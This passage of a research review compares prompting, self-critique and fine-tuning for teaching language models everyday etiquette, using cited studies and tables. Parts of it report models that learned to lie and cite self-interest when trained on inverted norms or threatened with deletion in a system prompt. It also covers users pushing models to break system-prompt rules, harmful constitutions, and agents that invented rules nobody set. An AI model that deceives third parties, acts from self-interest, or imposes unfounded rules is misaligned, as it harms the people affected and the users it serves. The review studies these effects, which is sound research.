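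The researchers also made a version in which every norm was optional ("It is okay to tip your server") and both actions were acceptable. They fine-tuned models to label an action as moral or immoral given the norm, and tested them on the norms least like those in training.

| Model | Trained on original norms: accuracy on original / inverted (%) | Trained on inverted norms: original / inverted (%) | Trained on all three versions: original / inverted (%) |
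|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 78.0 / 22.1 | 23.6 / 77.0 | 70.0 / 65.1 |
| BERT-base | 80.7 / 22.2 | 30.3 / 80.7 | 75.4 / 74.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.5 / 43.7 | 23.1 / 91.4 | 89.1 / 86.4 |
| ALBERT | 94.2 / 45.5 | 27.8 / 93.0 | 90.8 / 88.1 |

DistilBERT's scores of 78.0 and 22.1 add up to almost exactly 100, as we would expect from a model that labelled the action without regard to whether the norm called it rude or nice. RoBERTa and ALBERT made more use of the norm, but on the inverted norms they still scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without the results on inverted norms, ALBERT's 94.2 per cent on unfamiliar norms would have looked like evidence that it had learned to apply norms in general.

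Training on all three versions largely fixed this. The same action was right under one norm and wrong under another, so the models had to use the norm to predict the label correctly. Variety may help Reflect-Reasoning for a similar reason. It draws its training principles at random, and it kept most of its advantage in medicine and finance.

The models also learned the inverted norms nearly as well as the original ones, which is encouraging for groups with unusual manners. But the norms were inverted automatically rather than drawn from a real community's etiquette. The models were small, with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and they only labelled actions.

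### Gains inside and outside the training data

The most relevant recent evidence on everyday norms comes from *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026). Its 9,261 scenarios cover 75 countries and draw on the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on customs. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model must say what the host should do with it. According to the Atlas, people there don't open gifts straight away. Two LLM judges decided whether the model's advice matched the documented norm.

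The researchers fine-tuned three models on scenarios from 67 countries, using reference answers written by a larger model. They then tested the models on new scenarios from the same countries and from eight others. The prompt named the country but not the norm.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train a related skill, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. An assistant needs this skill, called theory of mind, to realise that Maya is still counting on her guest. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on three collections of theory-of-mind questions, separately and in combination, rewarding it for correct answers. They kept a fourth collection, OpenToM, for testing.

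| Study and model | Training data | Familiar data: before → after (%) | Unfamiliar data: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arif and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Norms of 67 countries | 58.6 → 70.4 | Eight other countries: 60.2 → 67.0 |
| Arif and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B | Norms of 67 countries | 63.9 → 73.9 | Eight other countries: 62.5 → 70.5 |
| Arif and colleagues, Qwen-3.5-27B | Norms of 67 countries | 73.7 → 78.2 | Eight other countries: 73.7 → 77.3 |
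| Sarangi and Salam, Qwen2.5-7B | HiToM (stories about beliefs) | 44.4 → 82.9 | OpenToM: 59.2 → 59.9 |
| Sarangi and Salam, Qwen2.5-7B | FANToM (conversations) | 27.0 → 91.5 | OpenToM: 59.2 → 59.9 |

In the study of countries, the gain on unfamiliar data was 58 to 80 per cent as large as the gain on familiar data. In the theory-of-mind study, almost none of the gain carried over. The new countries were a much easier test, so these results don't show that supervised fine-tuning generalizes and reinforcement learning doesn't. The same model wrote all the country scenarios from the same reference work, in the same format, and neighbouring countries often have similar customs. A fine-tuned model that learned about gifts in one country may have reused the answer for a neighbouring one.

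Theory-of-mind training carried over poorly to a new question format. The researchers trained models on FANToM's yes-or-no questions, then tested them on its questions that ask for a list of the people who know something. The best trained model scored 45.9 per cent on these, compared with 43.0 per cent for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step.

Sarangi and Salam suspect that the models learned patterns in the datasets. HiToM's questions range from what one person believes to four layers of belief (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks). They left the four-layer questions out of training, yet the trained model got 94.2 per cent of them right and only 73.3 per cent of the simplest ones. A model that kept track of beliefs should do better on the simple questions. HiToM builds its stories from templates, which probably offer some shortcut.

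Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *TimeHC-RL* and were more optimistic about it. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on several social datasets, including HiToM questions with one or two layers of belief. Accuracy on questions with four layers rose from 26 to 64 per cent, which they present as evidence that reinforcement learning extends the depth of a model's reasoning. The pattern in Sarangi and Salam's results is a reason to be careful with that interpretation.

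Hou and colleagues also included 2,000 training questions from Social IQa, the dataset closest to everyday life. Accuracy rose only from 77 to 78 per cent, even though the test questions came from the same dataset. The model apparently already had most of the ability this training could give it. Supervised fine-tuning on bare answers lowered accuracy to 25 per cent. Hou and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, but such a low score on questions from a dataset used in training suggests that something had gone wrong with the supervised training.

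*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) reports much larger gains on what it calls out-of-distribution dilemmas. An and Du used reinforcement learning on 119 dilemmas to train a 4-billion-parameter model to make decisions in line with a particular ethical theory, then tested it on 50 others. On their scale from 0 to 1, the model's preference for utilitarian choices rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and for duty-based choices from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics brought no gain.

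All the dilemmas came from one dataset and offered two options, so only the stories were new. The researchers report the best score that each model reached on the 50 test dilemmas during training, which makes the gains look larger than a developer could expect. The duty score, for example, fell again in the second half of training. A single moral theory can also settle many dilemmas like whether to kill a wounded enemy, but it is hard to think of one that would cover the norms for both wedding cancellations and birthday presents.

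A way of handling the input seems to carry over best in these studies. When the prompt stated a false norm about a country, the models that Arif and colleagues had trained in the ordinary way followed it even more often than before training. The researchers then added training examples in which the answer corrects the false norm. In the eight countries they had never trained on, the models then gave advice that fitted the true norm in 86 to 93 per cent of such cases, about as often as in the countries they had trained on. They must therefore have learned something more general about when to doubt a stated norm.

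### Predicting what strangers will answer

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from a related task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers that about 400,000 Americans gave in 210 experiments. The model receives a person's age, sex, race and other details, along with what the person read, and predicts their answer to a question, such as how worried they are about the economy on a scale from 1 to 7. They trained the model on 170 experiments and tested it on the other 40.

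The main score was the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real answers, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. Lower is better. Supervised fine-tuning improved Qwen2.5-14B's score from 0.205 to 0.151. GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, scored 0.174 with a plain prompt. Resampling the real answers gave 0.125, which is roughly the best any model could do.

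The experiments and their subjects were unfamiliar to the model, so it can't have relied only on near-copies in its training data. But the improvement is smaller than it first appears. Before training, Qwen did no better than uniform guessing (0.203), and just asking it to reason first improved its score to 0.166. GPT-4o reached 0.161 with five examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned model therefore beat the best prompt by about 6 per cent, not the 13 per cent that Kolluri and colleagues emphasise.

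The gains also shrank as the test moved further from the training data. For Llama 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning reduced the distance by 65 per cent when the experiment was familiar and only the condition was new (for example, people read a different message). It reduced the distance by 44 per cent when the question was new, and by 30 per cent when the whole experiment was new. The comparison is rough because the three tests used different data. Still, it fits a moderate version of the sceptics' view, that similarity to the training data helps a great deal but isn't necessary.

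Supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen's accuracy at predicting individuals in the new experiments from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent. A model can match the spread of people's answers better and still predict individuals less accurately. If answers are spread evenly over 3, 4 and 5, a model that always predicts 4 is off by 0.67 on average. One that predicts 3, 4 and 5 equally often reproduces the spread but is off by 0.89. DPO, which trained the model to tell individuals apart, raised accuracy to 74.0 per cent but improved the match to the distribution less than supervised fine-tuning did.

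An assistant that follows norms has to do more than predict behaviour. If a third of wedding guests who drop out late would invent an illness, a perfect predictor of behaviour would invent one a third of the time. Maya's friends may all expect such lies from one another and still disapprove of them. In Bicchieri's terms, forecasts of what people do capture empirical expectations, whereas the assistant also needs normative ones. Questions about what guests ought to do would come closer to capturing those, but many of the questions in these experiments concern attitudes and worries with no norm attached. A user here also doesn't want a model that reproduces the full range of human answers, since that range includes the curt message.

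### The comparison that nobody has run

No study appears to run prompting, self-critique and fine-tuning on the same test of everyday norms and then change the situations or the norms, though several come close. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compares prompting strategies, including self-correction, on two collections of moral judgements, but doesn't test fine-tuning. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning on 156 dilemmas from literature with the untrained model, which gets four worked examples in its prompt. Hou and colleagues compared training with two ways of using more computation per answer, and found that longer thinking didn't improve models' understanding of social situations, but they made the model continue its reasoning rather than criticise a draft. Bell and colleagues tested all three methods in their first study, but they used unusual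 principles and tested the fine-tuned model on the same principles it had trained on.

Arif and colleagues offer the best comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on everyday norms. In the eight new countries, the fine-tuned models gave suitable advice 67 to 77 per cent of the time when the prompt named only the country. Models without fine-tuning did so 92 to 95 per cent of the time when the prompt also stated the true norm. Adding one correct sentence to the prompt thus helped far more than training on 67 other countries, although that sentence nearly gives away the answer.

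Arif and colleagues could test self-critique by adding one condition to their experiment, in which the untrained model reviews its draft before answering. The review might not add much, because the models may already have been using most of what they knew. When the models chose between two options, they picked the documented behaviour in 76 to 87 per cent of all scenarios, but they recommended it in only 58 to 75 per cent of their own answers. Arif and colleagues take this as a gap between choosing the right behaviour and producing it. But a model that knows nothing would still pick correctly half the time. If we assume that the models guessed whenever they didn't know the norm, they knew it in about 51, 67 and 75 per cent of scenarios, and their own answers were right in 58, 63 and 75 per cent. The assumption is crude, since models without the relevant knowledge tend to fall back on the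 customs of English-speaking countries, but the conclusion holds if it is even roughly right.

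## When instructions and training disagree

Suppose the user adds a line to the request: "One sentence, no apology, say I have food poisoning." If developers have trained the model on considerate cancellations, its parameters make an apology likely, while the new line makes one unlikely. The probability of each answer depends on both, and neither has built-in priority, so researchers have to test which one prevails. Text that conflicts with the training can also come from a deployer, who may put bad norms in the system prompt, or from a long conversation, which can shift a model's judgement without containing any instruction.

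### Prompts against training on inverted norms

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that conflicted with their training. They took 2,894 situations about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday rules of thumb, and had GPT-5-mini expand each one into a post of about 250 words. They then used LoRA to train two versions of each of three open models, LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B.

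One version learned to write the original rule of thumb and its matching action. The other learned to write inverted rules and actions, which GPT-5-mini wrote from the viewpoint of someone who expects a hostile audience and wants to protect their reputation. For a late cancellation, an inverted rule might be "Give no reasons, because people will only pick them apart."

The untrained version and both trained versions of each model then answered 100 dilemmas in which an assistant has discovered a secret. For each dilemma, the model had to choose between two actions, usually keeping or revealing the secret, and give a reason. In one dilemma, the assistant can reveal that its user, Dave, is mining cryptocurrency on his company's server, or claim that he is running a simulation.

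The researchers used three system prompts. In the neutral one, they only asked for a choice and a reason. In the positive one, they described truth as the highest good and told the model to choose it over keeping a secret. In the negative one, they told the model to protect its user and to lie if necessary, and said that leaking secrets would lead to its deletion. Two researchers read 180 of each model's 900 answers, without knowing which condition each answer came from, and sorted the reasons into rules and policies, moral principles, self-interest, and confusion or contradiction.

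With the neutral prompt, the untrained LLaMA cited rules and moral principles in 40 per cent of its answers each, which leaves about 20 per cent for self-interest. Training on inverted norms raised the share citing self-interest to 85 per cent. With the positive prompt, all three versions of LLaMA cited moral principles every time. With the negative prompt, 85 per cent of the untrained model's reasons were self-interested.

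A prompt can therefore undo this training or imitate it. But each of the nine conditions had only 20 answers, so 85 per cent means 17 answers, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent. The rise from 20 to 85 per cent is too large to be chance, but the two identical figures don't show that the negative prompt and the training were equally strong. Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the version trained on the original norms resisted the negative prompt slightly more, because 15 per cent of its reasons still cited rules, but that is only three answers.

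The training was also light, with at most 300 steps and added matrices of width 4. The positive prompt stated both the right choice and the principle behind it, which left the model little to decide. For Maya's guest, an equivalent prompt would be "You must apologise and must not invent an excuse" rather than "mind the etiquette".

A vaguer prompt did much worse in the study's other test. The system prompt asked for a "moral" rule of thumb, and the models wrote a rule and an action for each of 1,819 new situations. The LLaMA trained on inverted norms still got 64 per cent of the situations wrong. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because this one asked for the same kind of answer as the training had. Still, a deployer probably shouldn't rely on a general reminder to overcome bad training.

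The results for the other two models are more mixed. Qwen still cited moral principles in about 70 per cent of its answers after training on inverted norms, although the negative prompt made all its versions cite self-interest. Pixtral cited self-interest in about 65 per cent of its answers after the same training, but around 55 per cent of its answers had been confused or contradictory before any training, so some of the change may just come from learning to give usable answers.

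The categories are also debatable. Nguyen and colleagues designed the dilemmas so that keeping the secret was the safe option and the norms in Social Chemistry 101 favoured revealing it. The LLaMA trained on inverted norms tended to keep the secret, so it often chose the option designed to be safe, though in Dave's case this meant lying. The coders also counted "protect the user" as self-interest, though another reader might call it loyalty. The experiment is good evidence that training and prompts change the reasons a model gives, but weaker evidence that its conduct got worse.

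### When training on good norms lowers the score

Nguyen and colleagues got a less expected result on the 1,819 new situations. Two LLM judges rated whether each answer matched the original norm and whether the action fitted the rule. The table uses one judge's ratings, and some figures for Pixtral are calculated from the others.

| Model | Training | Correct, and action fits rule (%) | Correct, but action doesn't fit (%) | Incorrect (%) |
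|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | None | 90.3 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| LLaMA | Original norms | 67.4 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA | Inverted norms | 18.9 | 17.5 | 63.6 |
| Qwen | None | 94.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen | Original norms | 61.6 | 21.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen | Inverted norms | 37.8 | 11.9 | 50.4 |
| Pixtral | None | 39.0 | 14.8 | 46.1 |
| Pixtral | Original norms | 25.6 | 40.2 | 34.2 |
| Pixtral | Inverted norms | 19.7 | 13.6 | 66.7 |

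Training LLaMA on the original norms lowered its share of correct and consistent answers from 90.3 to 67.4 per cent. Most of that drop comes from actions that no longer fitted the rule. The share of all correct answers, consistent or not, fell less, from 91.5 to 83.1 per cent. The judges agreed well about correctness (0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about whether the action fitted the rule (0.25), so the smaller drop is more reliable.

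The training texts may explain much of it. The original rules averaged about 10 words and the actions about 7, so the models probably learned to write short answers that gave the judges little information to base their ratings on. The judges also rated LLaMA's answers as much less explicit about their stance after this training.

The format of Social Chemistry 101 may have caused further mismatches. Its "action" is often the behavior the rule is about, such as "cancelling at the last minute" for "it's rude to cancel at the last minute". A model that copied this format would state a correct rule and then give the behavior it condemns as the action, which a judge would mark as a poor fit. By contrast, GPT-5-mini wrote the inverted rules and actions together, and the models trained on them almost never gave an incorrect answer whose action didn't fit the rule.

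Another explanation is that LLaMA and Qwen were already so good that training on 2,894 brief examples could improve them only a little. Pixtral's results support this. Its accuracy started at only 54 per cent and rose to 66 per cent after training on the original norms, even though its actions fitted its rules less often. A developer who fine-tunes a capable model on an old dataset of manners could well make its messages to Maya worse, because the model would pick up the dataset's style along with norms it had already learned.

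Text length also makes the two kinds of training hard to compare. The inverted rules averaged 24 words and the actions 26, so each example gave the model much more text to learn from. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that one model wrote all the inverted norms, and that its style may account for part of the norms' effect.

### Stories that shift a judgement

A user might give no instruction about manners, but spend half an hour describing how friends abandoned them during an illness and then ask for the note to Maya. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether negative stories change a model's moral judgement. They gave ten mostly older models such stories and then asked them questions from Moral Scenarios, part of a well-known exam for language models. Each question describes two acts and asks which, if either, is clearly wrong.

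The researchers used 300 stories. One hundred of them adapted real homicide cases, and the rest described more ordinary wrongs, such as deceiving people or invading their privacy. Accuracy fell by 12 to 31 per cent on average. After the homicide stories, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped from 60 to 49 per cent and Mistral 7B's from 53 to 39 per cent, while that of a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model hardly changed.

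These drops overstate the effect on a single judgement, because a model has to judge both acts correctly to get a question right. If its two judgements are independent, 60 per cent accuracy on questions corresponds to about 77 per cent on single acts, and 49 per cent corresponds to about 70 per cent.

The errors also differed between models. Yu and colleagues report that GPT and DeepSeek models became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B became too strict and objected to harmless behaviour. After such stories, one model might accept the food poisoning excuse and another might object to any cancellation. Most of the extra errors were in ambiguous cases and questions about vulnerable people.

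The main weakness of the experiment is its baseline, in which the models read no story. Any long and irrelevant text might distract a model, so the study needed a condition with neutral stories of the same length. Two comparisons partly make up for this. Stories in the first person did more damage than similar ones in the third person, and stories about mistreating vulnerable people did more damage to answers to questions about such people than the homicide stories did. Distraction alone wouldn't explain either result, but it is still unknown how much of the effect comes from the negative content.

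Yu and colleagues also compared the models' advice with and without stories. After reading stories about bullying that nobody stopped, a model told a student not to expect help from teachers or classmates. Without the stories, it had suggested talking to someone trustworthy. These are selected examples, reported without rates. They are also harder to judge than the exam results, because a user's story can be relevant. If Maya's friends routinely cancel on one another, the expectation of a careful apology is weaker in that group, and a good assistant should take this into account. A shift in judgement is clearly a fault only when the story is irrelevant to the question, as in the exam.

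The researchers suggest repeating reminders about empathy and fairness during long conversations, monitoring the model's reasoning, or periodically clearing its context, but they report no measurements for any of these. Reminders would be easy to test on the same questions, and the positive prompt's strong effect on LLaMA is some reason to think they would help.

### Making a system prompt harder to override

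Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared training with inference-time methods for making a model follow its system prompt. They took real system prompts from two public collections of custom assistants and found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt. A guardrail is an instruction with a clear pass or fail, such as answering only in English. That excludes an instruction to be humorous and would exclude one to be considerate, though "Don't invent an excuse" would probably count. The evidence therefore concerns deployers' rules more than manners.

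The researchers tried two inference-time methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One was a form of self-critique, in which the model received its answer back and edited it to follow the system prompt better. The other, classifier-free guidance, computes the probability of each next piece of text twice, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

log score = log p(without) + γ × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

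Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary model. Suppose the word "sorry" has a probability of 0.05 without the system prompt and 0.20 with it. Setting γ to 1.5 then raises its score to 0.40, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The method needs access to the model's probabilities and roughly doubles the computation, so many deployers who rent a commercial model can't use it.

Training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 151,000 examples, followed by DPO on about 30,000 pairs. In some pairs, the worse answer was a reply to the same user under a different system prompt, so the model had to use the system prompt to tell the answers apart.

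| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Handwritten tests (%) | Distracting examples (%) | Users who push against rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 |
| Self-critique | 51.5 | 69.8 | 50.5 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 57.7 | 78.8 | 64.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| Both, with self-critique | 67.8 | 82.5 | 79.6 |
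| Both, with classifier-free guidance | 68.2 | 83.9 | 86.6 |

The requests in the handwritten tests either fitted the system prompt or conflicted with it. In the second column, the conversation included examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, which could lead the model away from its job. In the third, users tried to get the model to break rules in its system prompt, sometimes with deliberate tricks.

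Training helped most. Self-critique gave mixed results. It raised the score on the handwritten tests by about four points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered the score when users pushed against the rules. The model reviews its draft in the same conversation as the user's message, so whatever misled it the first time can mislead it again. For example, a model that has accepted the request "say I have food poisoning" may check its draft against that request and find nothing wrong.

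The table also shows that supervised fine-tuning more than halved the score on distracting examples. DPO fixed this, perhaps because Mu and colleagues mostly paired good answers with clearly worse ones, which Bell and colleagues did not do in their weak test of DPO.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and more recent ones may well do better. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, already scored 83.3 per cent on the handwritten tests and 93.5 per cent when users pushed against the rules. Mu and colleagues suspect that effective self-reflection requires reinforcement learning, which models of this kind receive. But DeepSeek R1 scored only 46.9 per cent on the handwritten tests, so reasoning training wasn't enough by itself.

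In a separate stress test, Mu and colleagues added up to 20 simple rules to the system prompt of an adventure game, each saying what to output in certain conditions. Every model tested, including o3-mini, did worse as the number of rules grew, with pass rates approaching zero, although nobody was trying to make the models fail. A model given 20 norms in a wedding-planning service's prompt might therefore ignore some of them even when no instruction contradicts them.

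In this study, training complemented prompting by making the model follow whatever its deployer wrote, so the deployer could still change the norms in minutes. Reflect-Reasoning is meant to do the same. This kind of training makes a model depend more on its prompt, whereas training it to follow particular norms makes it depend less on the prompt.

### What happened with harmful constitutions

A model that follows whatever principles it is given might follow harmful ones. Bell and colleagues tested this by giving models a constitution of harmful principles before and after Reflect-Reasoning training. The models largely remained safe, complying with harmful requests only 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the time, whether the constitution was harmful or ordinary. Bell and colleagues report that Reflect, the earlier method of prompted review and revision, was also generally ineffective at "un-aligning"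 a model.

On a separate set of openly harmful requests, the untrained model complied with 3.1 per cent under a harmful constitution and the trained one with 1.9 per cent. With no constitution, both complied more often, at 7.5 per cent, which seems odd. An openly harmful list may make it obvious that something is wrong, so the model refuses more readily. If so, we can learn little from this test about subtler lists, in which one bad norm sits among eleven reasonable ones.

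The constitution affected bias more in the untrained model than in the trained one. On questions that didn't contain enough information to identify the right person, the untrained model's bias score was 0.302 under a constitution that encouraged bias and 0.040 under one that discouraged it, where zero means no bias either way. After training, the scores were −0.006 and 0.012. Some of this apparent improvement may be the excessive caution the trained model showed on questions that did contain the answer.

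Developers have worked for years to make models refuse dangerous requests but have done comparatively little to make them refuse to be rude. A model would probably follow a constitution that called for curt messages and convenient excuses, because nothing in it would be dangerous. The tests of harmful constitutions are therefore no reason to expect a model to keep its ordinary manners when instructed otherwise.

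### Who should be able to change the norms

Deployers want to be able to change a model's manners with a prompt, so that a service in Algiers, for example, can replace American wedding etiquette with local customs. But the deployer's instructions, the user's messages and any email the user pastes in all reach the model as text. If text easily changes the model's behavior, anyone who can add text has some influence over that behavior.

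Making the model less responsive to all text would remove a quality that deployers value. The alternative is to make its response depend on who wrote the text. Mu and colleagues tried this by training models to prioritize the system prompt. If a wedding service's system prompt rules out invented excuses, such a model should write the user's one-line message without mentioning food poisoning. This works only when the deployer's norms are good. Nguyen and colleagues put the order to lie in the system prompt itself, and a model trained to prioritize system prompts would probably have obeyed it more faithfully.

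Some limits therefore have to come from training, but training doesn't need to settle every norm. A developer could train a model to accept unusual manners but question an instruction that would harm or deceive someone else, just as Arif and colleagues taught models to doubt false claims about customs. Deciding where that limit lies is difficult because people disagree about white lies, and a model that objected to every polite excuse would be tiresome to use.

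Leaving the apology out of the wedding message is arguably the user's choice, since the user will face most of the consequences if Maya is offended. The invented illness is different because it deceives Maya, who isn't part of the conversation and can't give the model instructions. If the user asks for the lie, only the deployer's prompt or the model's training can protect her.

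## Norms that nobody has written down

Self-critique and fine-tuning, like prompting, have trouble with unwritten norms, such as the one in Maya's family about telling her sister and never the bride. A model reviewing its draft has no statement of the norm to check it against, and would probably approve a warm, apologetic message to Maya herself. Fine-tuning has a similar problem because developers have no training examples from the family.

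The family's group chat would still show how people reacted to earlier guests. A deployer could put the chat in the prompt, or have the model reason about why some guests got cold replies. A developer could train a model in the general skill of learning from such reactions. Researchers have tried versions of each.

### A café with its own rules

In NormGym, Li and colleagues have a model control a newcomer in a simulated grid café with up to nine other customers. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Simple planning programs control the other customers, nearly all of whom follow a hidden norm. When anyone breaks it, a red cross appears on them for one step. Nothing physically prevents a violation, so the newcomer can't discover the norm by having a move blocked.

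The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary and belong to four families.

| Family | Norms | What they restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where customers may go | Leave only through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when each customer may move | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Where customers stand in a queue | Queue in a zigzag that starts to the right |
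| Allocation | 11 | Who may use a shared resource | Customers in orange sit top left, green bottom left, blue bottom right |

The model has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it receives a picture of the café and a list of positions, chooses whether to move or wait, and writes down its best guess at the norm. The researchers then freeze the last guess and give it to the model in three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout, such as a library or a bank.

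An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm, so the newcomer can't succeed by standing still. The researchers arranged the doors, seats and customers so that the most direct route breaks the norm. A planner that ignored the norm reached every goal but had no successful episodes, because it broke the norm in each one.

| Who controls the newcomer | Success in the café (%) | Success in other layouts (%) | Goals reached in the café (%) |
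|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human performance for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 4 per cent of episodes. The two strongest models did nearly as well in other layouts as in the café, so they had mostly learned the norm rather than particular routes.

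### What changes when the model is told

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, so about five-sixths of its failures came from not knowing the norm. It still failed in 9.3 per cent of cases. These were failures to act on the norm, since a planner with the same information succeeded every time. Li and colleagues didn't repeat this with Claude Opus 5, so we can't divide its failures in the same way.

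The gap was widest for queues, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 20.8 per cent of episodes without the norm and 91.7 per cent with it. It was narrowest for access norms, where the rates were 69.4 and 100 per cent. A newcomer can learn from one red cross that a door is forbidden, but a zigzag queue involves several customers and can take many shapes.

Models also invented norms. The researchers split each final guess into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of Claude Opus 5's rules, 43 per cent were additions with no basis in the true norm. In one case the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added that customers must keep clear of the doorways and use a particular exit route. Invented rules can make a newcomer avoid an acceptable route, which may be one reason GPT-5.6 Sol also reached more of its goals once it had the true norm.

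The human score counts only the best performance on each norm, so it isn't evidence that people are much better at this. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, an average of four people per norm. The test was meant only to check that the puzzles were solvable. The results by family fit 22 successes out of 25. If each person had a 40 per cent chance of success, at least one of four people would succeed 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), which is about the same rate. The average participant may therefore have done no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

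### Models learn mainly from their own mistakes

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the newcomers kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses. Guesses improved most after a model broke the norm itself, less after other customers broke it, and hardly at all after the model watched others behave acceptably.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that customers must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It maintained this conclusion from step 40 to step 96, even though other customers made 173 such moves in that time without receiving a red cross. It revised the conclusion only when it was itself penalised.

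In NormGym, sanctions are automatic, so a single unpunished move rules out a supposed prohibition. Real groups are less consistent, but 173 unpunished moves would still be overwhelming evidence against one. If a community punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be about one in 80 million (0.9¹⁷³).

The design of the prompts may explain part of this failure. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the prompt includes a written notice of the violation, and the model's memory records up to five such violations from earlier in the episode. When another customer breaks it, the model sees only a red cross in the picture. The memory covers the last ten steps and lists the other customers' positions, but not their crosses. To remember a cross, the model has to notice it and mention it in its reasoning.

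Li and colleagues don't discuss this difference. Recording everyone's sanctions in the same way would show how much of the result comes from the model and how much from its notes. The notes don't look like the whole explanation, because at an average of about three moves per step, the last ten steps would have contained around 30 of the 173 moves.

The weakness matters for the wedding message because an assistant that learns only from its own mistakes would have to offend the bride before it could learn the norm. Even then it may not learn, since Maya would show her annoyance to the user and not to the assistant. The only evidence available before the message is sent is how the family treated earlier guests, and these models used that kind of evidence least.

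### Training the skill instead of the norm

A supporter of fine-tuning could reply that nobody had trained these models to learn from sanctions. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each family of norms, using 33 norms for training and holding out 17.

The study compared four training tasks. In the first, the model reads a history of the café and picks the norm from a list. In the second, it chooses the newcomer's next move. In the third, it judges whether another customer's move breaks the norm. The fourth mixes choosing moves with judging them. All of them used reinforcement learning similar to GRPO, with four answers to each prompt.

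| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before → after (%) | Success in the full test (%) | Goals reached in the full test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Pick the norm | 16.6 → 47.0 | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| Choose a move | 26.0 → 55.7 | 2.0 | 43.1 |
| Judge others' moves | 53.4 → 79.9 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Choose and judge | 39.7 → 70.2 | 13.7 | 44.1 |

The model learned the exercises, and its accuracy rose on norms it had never trained on. But little of this carried over to the full test, where it had to work out a norm over 200 steps and then follow it. The best result, 13.7 per cent, is seven successes in 51 episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 7 and 26 per cent. Even after training, the models barely changed their guesses when they saw other customers' behaviour or sanctions.

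This transfer was fairly easy because the held-out norms closely resembled the training norms. For example, a model could be trained on "leave only through the left door" and tested on "leave only through the bottom door." The experiment doesn't show whether training on door norms would help a model follow norms about queues, let alone wedding etiquette.

Results from a model this small can show that practising the separate parts of a skill doesn't guarantee that the model will combine them, but not that the approach would fail for a stronger model. Before training, the small model reached less than a quarter of its goals, so it often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with norms. Part of its improvement may come from finding its way around the café better. Claude Opus 5 already reaches nearly all its goals and would have more to gain from practice with norms. The exercises also rewarded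 single answers, never a good guess at the end of 200 steps. Training a larger model on complete episodes would test fine-tuning much better.

Penalties alone can also teach a model to avoid acting. The researchers trained separate small neural networks from scratch for each norm, each for a million steps. Without penalties, the networks reached nearly every goal in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties for violations and collisions, they spent about 55 per cent of their steps waiting, and the better of two designs succeeded in only 12.7 per cent of episodes. A writing assistant trained mainly by penalties for rudeness might likewise learn to write as little as possible.

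### Copying habits along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues tested a small model, Gemma 3 4B, as a newcomer to a community that communicates only in writing. It discussed difficult exam questions with two other models that followed a hidden norm, such as including a star symbol or writing exactly three paragraphs. If its message broke the norm, the others replied "No response," so it lost their help with the question and got no hint about what it had done wrong.

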